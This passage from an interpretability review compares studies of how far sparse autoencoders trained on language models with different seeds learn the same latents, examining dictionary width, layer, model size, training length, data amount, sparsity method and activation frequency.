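| | Llama 3 8B | Pythia-160M | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shared fraction | 30% | 42% | 75% |
| Activation vectors | MLP output | MLP output | Residual stream |
| Width | 131,072 | 32,768 | 16,384 |
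| Latents per dimension | 32 | 43 | 21 |
| Vectors that must match | Encoder and decoder | Encoder and decoder | Decoder only |

The matching rule explains some of the gap, because also requiring the encoder vectors to match can only reduce the shared fraction. Limiting each latent to one partner makes little difference.

The SAEs on Pythia-160M were trained on eight times as many tokens as those on GPT-2. Longer training increases agreement, so some other difference must more than offset that effect to make agreement lower on Pythia-160M.

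Width and model don't seem to explain the whole gap either. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on the residual stream of a Pythia-160M version trained on deduplicated text. At layer 7, 57% of the latents were stable and about 10% unstable. Since stable latents return in at least 95% of runs, the average reappearance probability must be at least 56%. This is well above 42%, although the model is nearly the same and the width is identical. The remaining differences are the matching rule, the choice between MLP output and residual stream, and training details such as $k$. Applying both matching rules to one set of SAEs would show how much of the gap comes from the rule alone.

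### Width

On Pythia-160M, Paulo and Belrose found that wider dictionaries share a smaller fraction of their latents, and they conclude that SAEs "seem to diverge, rather than converge, with increasing scale". EleutherAI's post describes the same trend up to 131,072 latents. At that width, more than 30% of the latents count as different even under a looser rule, which requires only that the encoder and decoder matchings choose the same partner. The comparison stops there because the Hungarian algorithm already took eight hours and over 300 GB of memory.

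The results of Gerasimov and colleagues are more mixed. They trained TopK SAEs of three widths at three layers of three models. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of stable latents, followed by the percentage of unstable ones:

| Model and layer | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 33.9 / 21.9 | 35.6 / 16.1 | 38.7 / 8.8 |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 44.7 / 8.0 | 44.0 / 6.6 | 43.2 / 5.1 |
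| GPT-2, layer 10 | 48.4 / 3.1 | 47.0 / 3.5 | 43.3 / 4.0 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 42.1 / 13.6 | 55.8 / 10.9 | 63.4 / 4.9 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 51.3 / 6.2 | 56.9 / 9.6 | 31.6 / 46.8 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 10 | 46.1 / 6.4 | 52.7 / 7.7 | 45.6 / 11.4 |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 7 | 65.3 / 4.2 | 64.7 / 2.7 | 58.8 / 2.1 |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 12 | 56.3 / 1.3 | 54.8 / 1.2 | 48.2 / 2.4 |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 18 | 68.1 / 0.5 | 62.9 / 0.8 | 50.9 / 2.0 |

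From the narrowest to the widest dictionary, the stable share fell in seven of the nine rows, although in one (Pythia-160M, layer 10) it rose first and ended almost where it began. It rose in the other two, both at layer 4. The unstable share rose in five rows and fell in four. In GPT-2 at layer 7 and Gemma-2 at layer 7, both shares fell, so a larger part of the dictionary returned in some runs but not in others. On this evidence, wider dictionaries tend to have a smaller share of latents that nearly always return, but not always a larger share that almost never do.

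On layer 7 of Pythia-160M, the share of unstable latents jumps from 9.6% to 46.8% when the width doubles from 32,768 to 65,536, with no similar jump at the layers on either side. Dead latents are one possible cause, since most of them would have no counterpart in other runs. If so, the jump would reflect a training failure at that width rather than a general property of wide dictionaries.

Widening a dictionary without adding training tokens also changes how much training each latent gets. A latent learns from the reconstruction error only on the tokens where it fires, which is on average $k/n$ of the tokens when $k$ of $n$ latents are active. With $k = 64$ and 1 billion tokens, the average latent fires about 3.9 million times in an SAE of width 16,384, but only about 1 million times in one of width 65,536. Part of the apparent effect of width might therefore come from short training. Separating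 the two effects would require increasing the number of tokens in proportion to the width.

There is also some reason to expect that width has a real effect. Leask and colleagues inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction, so they carried information that the smaller SAE lacked, and others could replace similar latents already there. In a second experiment, they trained another SAE on the decoder vectors of a large SAE and found that many of the large SAE's latents break down into combinations of latents from a smaller one. A wider dictionary thus captures more information and divides it more finely. If there are several equally good ways to make the finer divisions, two wide dictionaries have more opportunities to differ than two narrow ones.

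### Layer and kind of activation

Agreement is lowest in early layers, at least in the small models. On the MLPs of Pythia-160M, Paulo and Belrose found nearly constant overlap across the middle layers and lower overlap in the earlier layers and the last one. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 21 SAEs for each layer of GPT-2's residual stream and found that the stable share rises with depth and the unstable share falls. At a width of 16,384, the unstable share is 21.9% at layer 4 and 3.1% at layer 10.

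Gemma-2 shows the same decline in unstable latents, from 4.2% to 0.5%, but its stable share is lowest at the middle of the three layers. In Pythia-160M, the unstable share falls between layers 4 and 7 and then stays about the same. A figure for one layer is therefore a poor guide to a whole model, and even the ranking of two models can change between layers. At layer 4 and a width of 65,536, Pythia-160M has a larger stable share than GPT-2 (63% against 39%), while at layer 7 it has a smaller one (32% against 43%).

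Paulo and Belrose found that agreement between runs drops at the end of the network, while Gerasimov and colleagues found that it keeps rising. The first study used MLP outputs in Pythia and the second used the residual stream in GPT-2, so either the model or the kind of activation could explain the difference. The kind of activation has no consistent effect across models. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs on MLP outputs agree more than those on the residual stream in GPT-2 and in SmolLM, another small language model, but not in Pythia.

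### Model size

Paulo and Belrose report that smaller models tend to have higher shared fractions. They kept the number of latents per dimension roughly constant, so larger models, which have longer activation vectors, also had wider SAEs. They give the ratio as 36, although 131,072 latents for Llama's 4,096 dimensions works out at 32. The training text also differed: the Pile for Pythia and RedPajama, another web collection, for Llama. The low shared fraction for Llama 3 8B, 30%, could therefore come from the size of the model, the width of the SAE, the text or a combination of these.

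Gerasimov and colleagues instead compare models at the same width, and their results show that SAEs trained on a larger model are not always less consistent between runs. Gemma-2 2B is more than ten times the size of GPT-2 or Pythia-160M, but its SAEs have fewer unstable latents at comparable depths. With 16,384 latents, the unstable share halfway through the network is 1.3% in Gemma-2 (layer 12), compared with 8.0% in GPT-2 and 6.2% in Pythia-160M (layer 7 in both).

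This comparison also changes the number of latents per dimension along with the model. Gemma-2's activation vectors have 2,304 entries, so a width of 16,384 gives it about seven latents per dimension, against 21 for the two smaller models. When two models have activation vectors of different lengths, their SAEs can match in width or in latents per dimension, but not both. A fair test of model size would need a range of widths for each model, to show whether the small model's curve lies above the large one's throughout.

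GPT-2 and Pythia-160M are easier to compare because their vectors have the same length. At layer 7, with the narrowest dictionaries, 51% of Pythia's latents are stable, against 45% of GPT-2's, and Pythia has slightly fewer unstable ones. The differences are larger at other layers and widths, but neither model is consistently more stable.

Lim and colleagues trained SAEs on four models with 16 latents per dimension and $k = 64$. A latent counts as stable here if it has a counterpart in both of the other two runs:

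| Model | Width | Training tokens | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 8,192 | 1 billion | 64.2% |
| Pythia-160M | 12,288 | 1 billion | 67.2% |
| Pythia-410M | 16,384 | 500 million | 56.2% |
| GPT-2 small | 12,288 | 500 million | 57.2% |

The two SAE sets with the lower figures had half the training, so those figures are weak evidence about the models. Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M are a fairer comparison, and agreement is slightly higher for Pythia-160M, the larger model with the wider dictionary. That pair isn't perfectly matched either, because training of the Pythia-160M SAEs broke off at 500 million tokens and resumed from the start of the text, so they saw the same 500 million tokens twice.

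SAEs trained on other kinds of network also vary between runs. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies physics-informed neural networks, which learn to solve differential equations, and trains three SAEs from different seeds on each one. The mean matched cosine is about 0.35, so most pairs are probably not close matches. The cosine expected by chance depends on the size of the networks' hidden layers, so this figure can't be compared directly with those for language models.

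### Training length

Longer training makes two runs more similar. Paulo and Belrose found that the shared fraction rises on Pythia-160M, and two later studies show how similarity changes as training proceeds.

Lim and colleagues saved their SAEs on Pythia-70M at six points between 50 million and 1 billion tokens. With $k = 64$ and $k = 128$, the stable share of all latents follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at about 64% and 56%, respectively. With $k = 256$, it stays near zero throughout. The change is clearest among latents that fire often enough to evaluate and that match in either both of the other runs or neither. Of these, 15% were stable at 50 million tokens and 76% at 1 billion. Researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether seeds matter, depending on when in training they compared the SAEs.

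Further training eventually stops reducing the share of unstable latents, the least repeatable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 with budgets from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, using a separate set of runs for each budget. The unstable share fell early and then levelled off at about 8%. It was already 8% to 10% at 1 billion tokens, depending on the comparison used, so ten times as much training made little difference. The stable share continued to rise, though by less and less. Most of the late improvement must therefore come from latents that already appeared in some runs and, with longer training, appear in nearly all.

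The 8% plateau was found on a single layer of GPT-2, and other layers or models may not plateau similarly. In the same model, SAEs at layer 4 have more than twice as many unstable latents after 1 billion tokens, and it isn't known whether that number would also stop declining. Still, the plateau makes it unlikely that instability in general is only due to unfinished training.

EleutherAI's post suggests that runs may disagree because they differ in feature absorption. Absorption occurs when a general latent, such as one for words that begin with L, fails to fire on "lion" because a more specific latent already covers that word. Two runs could absorb different words and so learn different latents. Paulo and Belrose later argued that absorption can't be the main cause, because it increases with longer training while disagreement between runs decreases. They also found no absorption in their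 own SAEs, but the available test was designed mostly for SAEs on the residual stream and might miss it in an MLP.

All of these experiments give every run the same text in the same order. Lim and colleagues point out that this probably makes the runs easier to match, since each starting point receives the same sequence of corrections. If so, the published figures overestimate how closely the results of two independent research groups would match. Braun and colleagues varied the data samples along with the starting weights and still found similar latents. This is reassuring for ReLU SAEs, but it is weak evidence about TopK SAEs, which depend more on the seed.

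### Amount of training data

An SAE can reach nearly its final reconstruction quality long before its latents settle. Ghosh and colleagues examined this in October 2026 by comparing SAEs trained on small subsets of the activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million activations. They used four types of SAE and one layer each of Gemma-2-2B, Qwen3-8B and Pythia-160M. To make the subsets, they kept 1%, 5% or 10% of the activation vectors (5, 25 or 50 million) as text streamed through the language model.

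SAEBench, a standard collection of tests, measures the functional quality of SAEs. One of its scores, loss recovered, measures how well the language model still predicts the next token when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation. A score of 1 means nothing is lost, and 0 means the reconstruction is no better than a vector of zeros. For BatchTopK SAEs with an average of 80 active latents on Qwen3-8B, the score was 0.984 after training on 5 million activations and 0.989 after 500 million. Some other scores, such as how well an automatic description predicts when a latent fires, didn't improve consistently with more data.

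The latents themselves were much further apart. Ghosh and colleagues matched each subset SAE to the 500-million reference using Paulo and Belrose's strict rule, which gave these shared fractions:

| Model and type of SAE | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
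| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |

BatchTopK SAEs trained on 50 million activations from Gemma-2-2B had an average loss recovered only 0.002 below the reference, a difference that was not statistically significant, but they shared fewer than three in ten latents with it. A researcher who stopped training once the reconstruction score stopped improving would have an SAE that reconstructs about as well as the reference but consists mostly of different latents.

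Many of the unshared latents were still converging toward a match. With 5 million activations on Gemma-2-2B, the encoder and decoder matchings chose the same partner for 67% of the BatchTopK latents, but the average cosine between matched decoder vectors was only 0.45. The shared fraction therefore depends heavily on the cosine threshold. For BatchTopK SAEs on Qwen3-8B with 50 million activations, 18% of the latents count as shared at a threshold of 0.7, 49% at 0.5 and 73% at 0.3. In the fully trained pair on Pythia-160M, by contrast, the latents had separated into close matches and poor ones.

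Each of these figures compares an SAE trained on little data with one trained on a lot, so it doesn't measure the effect of the seed alone. The figures are also hard to judge without a comparison between two 500-million runs with different seeds. A shared fraction of 29% would be close to the best one could expect if two such runs shared only 35% of their latents, but very low if they shared 90%.

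It is also unclear whether the runs started from different weights. Ghosh and colleagues print three example pairs of matched latents from the ReLU SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, and in two of them the two latents have the same position in their dictionaries (2782 and 2782, 1507 and 1507). With independent random starts, a matched pair would share a position at most about once in 16,000 times. A likely explanation is that the two SAEs started from the same weights. That would make their dictionaries easier to match, so SAEs from different seeds might agree even less at these data budgets.

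The experiment may have varied the length of training as well as the amount of data. Ghosh and colleagues describe the number of training steps as fixed, but they also state that training uses each selected activation only once. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, because with batches of 2,048, 5 million activations last for about 2,400 steps and 500 million for about 244,000. Repeating the small subsets until every SAE had taken the same number of steps would separate the effect of data from that of training length. It would also show whether longer training can make up for having little data.

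## TopK against ReLU and other ways of enforcing sparsity

Most of the runs compared so far used TopK SAEs. Agreement also depends on how an SAE keeps its activations sparse, but studies conflict on which method gives more consistent runs. Paulo and Belrose found that TopK SAEs vary more between runs than ReLU SAEs, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. Song and colleagues found that ReLU SAEs vary much more than TopK SAEs.

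### Less agreement with TopK on GPT-2

Paulo and Belrose trained ReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs on GPT-2. The two types with an L1 penalty, ReLU and Gated, shared more latents between runs than TopK did. The difference remained when they compared SAEs with the same sparsity.

Equal sparsity doesn't make the comparison fair, though, because a ReLU SAE usually reconstructs less well than a TopK SAE with the same number of active latents. If it captures only the most prominent patterns in the activations, two runs might agree simply because those patterns are easy to find. To check this, one needs the explained variance as well. Gerasimov and colleagues report both for SAEs with 16,384 latents at layer 7 of GPT-2:

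| SAE type | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
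| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary for several values of *k* at once, so the few strongest latents must give a good reconstruction on their own.

With a little over 60 active latents, 0.3% of the ReLU latents (about 50) are unstable, compared with 9.8% of the TopK latents (about 1,600). But the ReLU SAE leaves 16.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with only 10.8% for the TopK SAE.

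Poorer reconstruction alone doesn't account for ReLU's advantage. The ReLU SAE with 91 active latents and the TopK SAE with 32 have similar explained variance (0.856 and 0.862), yet the ReLU SAE has about a ninth as many unstable latents and a stable share 14.5 points higher. Its larger number of active latents can't be the reason, since more active latents go with a smaller stable share within each of the three types that have several rows.

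This match is possible only at the lower end of the range, because no ReLU SAE in the table reaches 0.892, the explained variance of a TopK SAE with *k* = 64. Between the two ReLU rows, the stable share falls by 4.6 percentage points while explained variance rises by 0.023. At that rate, a ReLU SAE at 0.892 would have a stable share of about 69%, still above TopK's 52%, but extrapolating from two rows is unreliable.

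JumpReLU and TopK are almost equally repeatable at around 30 active latents, but JumpReLU is more repeatable at higher levels. When both explain 0.902 of the variance, 3.8% of JumpReLU latents are unstable, compared with 11.8% of TopK latents. HierarchicalTopK with 64 active latents explains about as much variance as an ordinary TopK SAE with a *k* between 32 and 48, and has fewer unstable latents than TopK at either value. BatchTopK is indistinguishable from TopK. Gerasimov and colleagues infer that the fixed limit on active latents is the main source of seed dependence, and that it matters little whether the limit applies to each token or to a whole batch.

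### The effect of *k*

Within TopK, a larger *k* improves reconstruction but reduces agreement between runs. Gerasimov and colleagues saw the stable share drop from 62% to 50% as *k* rose from 32 to 80, while the unstable share more than doubled. On Pythia-160M, Paulo and Belrose also found that the shared fraction and the average matched cosine both fall as *k* increases.

Lim and colleagues tested larger values on Pythia-70M, with 8,192 latents and 1 billion training tokens. They count a latent as live if it fires at least 100 times in 1.31 million tokens of held-out text:

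| *k* | Live latents | Stable, as a share of all latents |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 97.3% | 64.2% |
| 128 | 89.4% | 55.7% |
| 256 | 21.4% | 3.4% |

Part of the drop in the stable share from *k* = 64 to *k* = 128 comes from latents that rarely or never fire. If nearly all stable latents are live, about 66% of live latents are stable at *k* = 64 and about 62% at *k* = 128, so the gap shrinks from 8.5 points to about 4.

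Dead latents don't fully explain the collapse at *k* = 256, since only about 16% of the live latents are stable there. But with so many latents dead, the remaining 1,750 or so must fill nearly all of the 256 places on each token. An average live latent therefore fires on roughly one token in seven, compared with fewer than one in a hundred at *k* = 64. Pythia-70M's activation vectors have only 512 entries, so a reconstruction from 256 directions is hardly sparse. The result at *k* = 256 looks more like a failed training run than a continuation of the trend.

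Lowering *k* does not always increase agreement between runs. Song and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with six values of *k* from 20 to 640. On Pythia-160M, PW-MCC was highest at 20, the smallest value they tried, but on Gemma-2 2B it was highest at 80 and lower at 20 and 40.

A reduction at low *k* makes sense if the model typically represents more features at once than the SAE is allowed to use. The SAE then has to drop some features or merge several into one latent, and different runs may do so differently. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that SAEs with the wrong number of active latents learn incorrect features. It treats high similarity between decoder vectors within one dictionary as a warning sign. For BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B, this similarity is lowest at about 200 active latents. For JumpReLU SAEs, the minimum is nearer 250 to 300, and the similarity rises much less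 beyond it. The paper suggests that this is because each JumpReLU latent can keep a threshold close to the right one even when too many latents are active overall. That would also fit JumpReLU's nearly constant stable share in the GPT-2 table.

Song and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong *k* on synthetic data in which exactly eight of 40 true directions were active at a time. Recovery of the true directions was best at *k* = 8 and fell more steeply below that value than above it, so they advise choosing a *k* slightly too high when in doubt. This is weak evidence for real models because the synthetic vectors had only eight dimensions. Any eight independent directions can reconstruct any vector in such a space exactly, so sparsity does little to identify which eight are the true ones.

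### Song and colleagues' opposite result

Song and colleagues' main synthetic experiment, with 16 true directions in eight dimensions, is better posed. Each of the 50,000 vectors combined three of the directions. The SAEs had 16 latents, and *k* was 3 for TopK, so the TopK SAE had the correct width and sparsity. In this test TopK scored 0.97 and ReLU only 0.63, which may be little better than chance. Over five seeds, agreement between runs rose along with recovery of the true directions, and the two ended at similar values. Song and colleagues had expected TopK to do well because a theorem guarantees a unique dictionary under certain conditions on sparsity, reconstruction and data.

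They found the same ranking on language models. For Pythia-160M, they trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on the residual stream at layer 8, with three seeds per setting. For Gemma-2 2B, they used 65,536 latents at layer 12 and two seeds. Training took 500 million tokens in both cases. For each type of SAE, they tried six levels of sparsity and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC:

| SAE type | PW-MCC, Pythia-160M | PW-MCC, Gemma-2 2B |
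|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.818 | 0.790 |
| BatchTopK | 0.766 | 0.740 |
| Gated | 0.737 | 0.703 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 0.627 | 0.584 |
| P-Anneal | 0.611 | 0.573 |
| JumpReLU | 0.495 | 0.741 |
| ReLU | 0.474 | 0.572 |

Matryoshka SAEs contain nested dictionaries, each of which must reconstruct the activations by itself. P-Anneal starts with an L1 penalty and gradually changes it into one closer to a count of the active latents.

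Song and colleagues present these scores as a correction to earlier pessimism. They write that other work found an overlap as low as 30% for "Standard SAEs", their name for ReLU SAEs, but that figure comes from Paulo and Belrose's comparison of TopK SAEs on Llama 3 8B. So it isn't evidence that ReLU SAEs are unreliable, and switching to TopK can't fix the low overlap.

### A known *k* and width do not guarantee recovery

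TopK may have won the synthetic test only because it had the right *k* and width, which researchers don't know for a language model. Width did affect its results. When Song and colleagues gave a TopK SAE twice as many latents as there were true directions, its matched cosine with the true directions was still 0.95, but agreement between runs was only 0.77. With a tenth as many latents as directions, the two scores were 0.75 and 0.60.

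Yet TopK can also fail with the right *k*. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, made synthetic data in 768 dimensions, with an average of 60 active directions per vector. They set *k* to 60 and used a million vectors, and trained each SAE for five passes over them. When all directions were equally common, the average matched cosine with the true dictionary was:

| True directions | ReLU | TopK |
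|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.982 |
| 6,144 | 0.970 | 0.810 |
| 9,216 | 0.777 | 0.227 |
| 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.181 |

TopK and ReLU SAEs recover the dictionary equally well in the smallest problem. ReLU does clearly better in the middle two. Both do badly in the largest, where TopK scores barely above the chance level of about 0.14. Choi and colleagues suggest that this sensitivity to the data explains why some synthetic studies report that SAEs recover the true dictionary and others report that they fail.

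The sign of the coefficients could also explain why the two synthetic studies differ. Song and colleagues drew their coefficients from a normal distribution, so about half were negative. A ReLU latent can't have a negative activation, so a ReLU SAE would need two latents for each direction, or 32 in total, and theirs had 16. The theoretical part of their paper defines a TopK encoder that selects the activations largest in absolute value and keeps their signs. If they also used this encoder in the experiment, the TopK SAE could represent the data exactly but the ReLU SAE could not. Choi and colleagues used only positive coefficients, which suit both types of SAE and match how SAEs normally work on language models.

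### Why ReLU scores so differently on language models

The results for TopK on language models are compatible, since a mean cosine of 0.82 and a moderate shared fraction can describe much the same dictionaries. Song and colleagues list the matched cosines for one pair of TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, and 13,640 of the 16,383 matches are above 0.58. At most 83% can therefore be above 0.7, and a mean of 0.82 implies that at least about 54% are. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 51% of latents were stable on the same model at a neighbouring layer and the same width, and that many others reappeared in some runs.

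The results conflict on ReLU, and the difference in metrics doesn't explain why. In the GPT-2 table, 81% of latents have a counterpart with cosine similarity above 0.7 in at least 95% of runs, so the mean maximum cosine must be at least 0.54 and is probably much higher. Song and colleagues report 0.47 on Pythia-160M.

Choi and colleagues' study is a closer comparison because they also trained on Pythia-160M for 500 million tokens, though one layer later, and averaged cosines over a one-to-one matching. With about 32 active latents, they obtained 0.90 for ReLU and 0.84 for TopK. The model, the amount of training and the metric are therefore unlikely to explain ReLU's poor result in Song and colleagues' study. The training recipe and the choice of settings are more likely explanations.

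Dead latents probably account for much of the difference. Song and colleagues report more of them in ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, which score lower on Pythia-160M, than in TopK and Gated SAEs. For ReLU, the distribution of matched cosines peaks near zero. If dead latents matched at 0.15 and live ones matched as well as TopK's, at 0.82, a dictionary with 52% dead latents would average 0.47. Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs had few dead latents even without an auxiliary loss. A low average caused by dead latents shows that training left much of the dictionary unused, but it doesn't show that the live latents depend more on the seed.

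The Gated SAEs support this reading. They also have an L1 penalty but reached 0.74 on Pythia-160M, so the penalty alone can't be what reduces agreement. JumpReLU's rise from 0.495 on Pythia-160M to 0.741 on Gemma-2 2B also suggests that the ranking depends on how well a training recipe suits a model.

Song and colleagues also compare each type at its own best setting, without matching sparsity or explained variance. On Pythia-160M, the best ReLU setting was the strongest penalty they tried, and the best TopK setting was the smallest *k*. Because these settings were at the edge of the range tested, both types might have scored higher outside it, and it is unclear which would have gained more. Unlike Gerasimov and colleagues, they didn't fix the length of the decoder vectors in their ReLU SAEs. Instead, their penalty multiplies each activation by the length of its decoder vector.

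Some of ReLU's advantage in the other studies may be an artefact of duplicates, meaning latents with nearly the same decoder vector. Choi and colleagues found many duplicates in ReLU dictionaries, and on Pythia-160M the ReLU SAEs also reconstructed less well. Duplicates can raise agreement, because twenty copies of one easily found direction in each run produce twenty good matches. One version of Choi and colleagues' method had 5,564 duplicates among 12,288 latents and scored higher than the version with almost none, but its score fell once they removed the duplicates. If the ReLU SAEs in the GPT-2 table contain many duplicates, their stable share of 81% overstates how many distinct directions recur across runs.

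On balance, the evidence favours ReLU over TopK on repeatability. Three studies that compare the two at similar sparsity on language models support this, and the main contrary result comes from ReLU SAEs with many unused latents. The size of the advantage is much less certain, because explained variance and duplicates both affect it.

### Local optima and discontinuity

Paulo and Belrose attribute disagreement between runs to the nonconvex loss function, which has many local optima. The starting weights determine which one a run reaches. The loss is nonconvex for every type of SAE because it depends on products of encoder and decoder weights. Nonconvexity can therefore explain why runs differ at all, but not why TopK runs differ more.

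One suggested reason that TopK autoencoders learn different latents in different runs is that TopK is discontinuous. When two latents compete for the last of the *k* places, a tiny change in the input or the weights can switch one off and the other on, making the reconstruction jump. During training, a slight difference in starting weights could thus decide which of the two learns from an input. A ReLU activation instead decreases continuously to zero.

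Two findings count against discontinuity as the main cause. First, JumpReLU and Gated SAEs are also discontinuous, since a latent jumps from zero to a positive value when it crosses its threshold or its gate opens. Yet Gated SAEs agreed more than TopK SAEs on GPT-2, and JumpReLU SAEs had fewer unstable latents. Second, the size of the jump depends on the *k*-th largest activation, which shrinks as *k* grows, so runs should be more alike at larger *k*. They were less alike in all three studies of *k*. Discontinuity may still play a part, because JumpReLU's stable share of about 60% is well below ReLU's.

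*AbsTopK* (2025) shows that ReLU corresponds to an L1 penalty, while JumpReLU and TopK correspond to an L0 penalty, which counts active latents. With the dictionary held fixed, finding the best activations is a convex problem under an L1 penalty, so any local optimum is also a global one, but it is not convex under an L0 penalty. This difference can't explain why JumpReLU has a third as many unstable latents as TopK at equal explained variance, because both correspond to an L0 penalty.

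### The L1 penalty as an extra constraint

A TopK SAE is trained without a sparsity penalty, so dictionaries that reconstruct equally well with *k* latents have the same loss. With an L1 penalty, the loss is lowest for whichever of them has the smallest total activation.

Suppose *cat* and *car* are perpendicular directions of length one, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each input contains only one of them. One run learns *cat* and *car*. Another learns *car* and the direction *cat − 2 car*, which is (0.45, −0.89) when scaled to length one. The second run can still rebuild *cat* exactly:

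$$(1, 0) = 2.24 \times (0.45, -0.89) + 2 \times (0, 1).$$

With *k* = 2, both dictionaries have zero error, and a TopK SAE could learn either. The cosine between *cat* and its counterpart is 0.45, so the *cat* latent would count as unshared. With *k* = 1, only the first dictionary has zero error, because the second needs two latents to reconstruct *cat*. An L1 penalty also favors the first dictionary, even when two latents may fire, because the total activation for *cat* is 1 in the first and 4.24 in the second.

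On this account, TopK runs agree less at larger *k* because more combinations reconstruct equally well, and ReLU and Gated runs agree more because an L1 penalty rules out many of those combinations. The account also fits HierarchicalTopK, whose dictionary has to work at several values of *k*, including small ones. In the GPT-2 table, the ReLU SAE with the stronger penalty, and therefore fewer active latents, is also more repeatable.

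The evidence for this is indirect, because ReLU and TopK SAEs differ in more than the penalty. At the start of training, for instance, an input activates roughly half of a ReLU SAE's latents but only *k* of a TopK SAE's, so each early input trains many more latents in the ReLU SAE. A direct test would be to add a small L1 penalty to a TopK SAE and leave everything else unchanged.

Even if the account is right, penalizing large activations does not necessarily lead to the model's own features. Suppose *cat* and *car* nearly always occur together with equal strength. Separate latents then have a total activation of 2, whereas a single latent for *cat + car* has an activation of only 1.41. An L1 penalty would push every run towards the merged latent, so the runs would be consistent with one another but miss both features.

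## Activation frequency and other predictors of which latents recur

The sparsity rule and *k* affect how much two runs agree overall, but every dictionary in these studies contains some latents that nearly always recur across runs and others that rarely do. Most researchers have only one trained SAE and would benefit from a way to tell the two kinds apart without training more, and the obvious clue is how often a latent fires.

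### How often shared and unshared latents fire

Paulo and Belrose counted how often each latent in one of their nine Pythia-160M SAEs fired on 10 million tokens, and compared these counts with the number of other runs that contained a counterpart. The latents that fired most often had counterparts in all eight other runs, and those that fired least often had none. Between these extremes the relation was not monotonic, and many unshared latents fired more often than the average latent found in every run. Paulo and Belrose took these latents as evidence that runs differ in feature absorption, but did not measure absorption directly.

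For GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues report that unstable latents fire on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%. With 64 of 16,384 latents active at a time, the average for the whole dictionary must be about 0.39%, so stable latents are only slightly more active than average. Unstable latents aren't necessarily rare, since one that fires on 0.18% of tokens would fire about 1.8 million times in 1 billion training tokens. However, a few very active latents could be raising the average for the unstable group.

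Song and colleagues found a steadier trend when they matched the latents of two TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M and grouped the pairs by frequency:

| Firings per million tokens | Latents | Matched cosine (mean ± spread) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.514 ± 0.280 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.742 ± 0.295 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 ± 0.209 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 ± 0.157 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.964 ± 0.087 |

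Mean matched cosine rises from each frequency group to the next, but most latents are in the middle three groups, where the spread within a group is larger than the differences between groups. If the spreads are standard deviations, frequency group accounts for only about 6% of the variance in matched cosine. Gated, ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs showed the same upward trend.

Song and colleagues' definition of frequency probably exaggerates the trend. They give each pair the lower of its two latents' frequencies. This changes little for two versions of the same latent, which fire about equally often, but unrelated latents may have very different frequencies, and using the lower one then moves the pair into a rarer group. Poor matches would therefore collect in the rare groups even if frequency had no effect on recurrence. Paulo and Belrose use the frequency in a single SAE, which avoids this problem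 and may be one reason they see a less regular pattern.

### Why a rare feature only weakly determines its latent

Suppose the model represents a feature by a direction of length one, and the feature is present on a fraction $p$ of tokens with strength $a$. If a latent's decoder vector has cosine $c$ with that direction, the best reconstruction it can give leaves a squared error of $a^2(1-c^2)$ each time the feature occurs. Averaged over all tokens, the feature adds

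$$p\,a^2\,(1-c^2)$$

to the loss. The most that training can gain by giving the feature its own latent is thus $p\,a^2$. For a feature present on 0.004% of tokens, this is a hundredth of the gain for an equally strong feature present on 0.4%.

This leads to disagreement in three ways. First, the dictionary has a limited number of latents, and training reduces the loss most by using them for features with a large $p\,a^2$. A feature near the cutoff may get a latent in one run and none in another. Second, a latent learns only from tokens on which it fires, so a rare feature's latent gets few updates, and each run's starting weights influence the result for longer. Third, the loss hardly changes if a rare feature's latent tilts away from the feature. The latent may end up as a mixture of that feature and another rare one, and different runs may mix different features.

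In most of these studies, all runs see the same activation vectors, so any quirks in a few examples affect every run alike. A shortage of examples would therefore make runs disagree only if different starting weights led to different results from the weak training signal. Two runs on different text would differ in both their starting weights and the quirks of their examples.

More training provides more examples of a rare feature, but it doesn't increase the feature's share of the loss or add capacity to the dictionary. This is consistent with the plateau on GPT-2, where about 8% of latents remained unstable after training on ten times as many tokens.

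The formula also implies that strength should matter as much as frequency. A feature that is ten times rarer but 3.2 times stronger adds the same amount to the loss.

### Synthetic data with common and rare features

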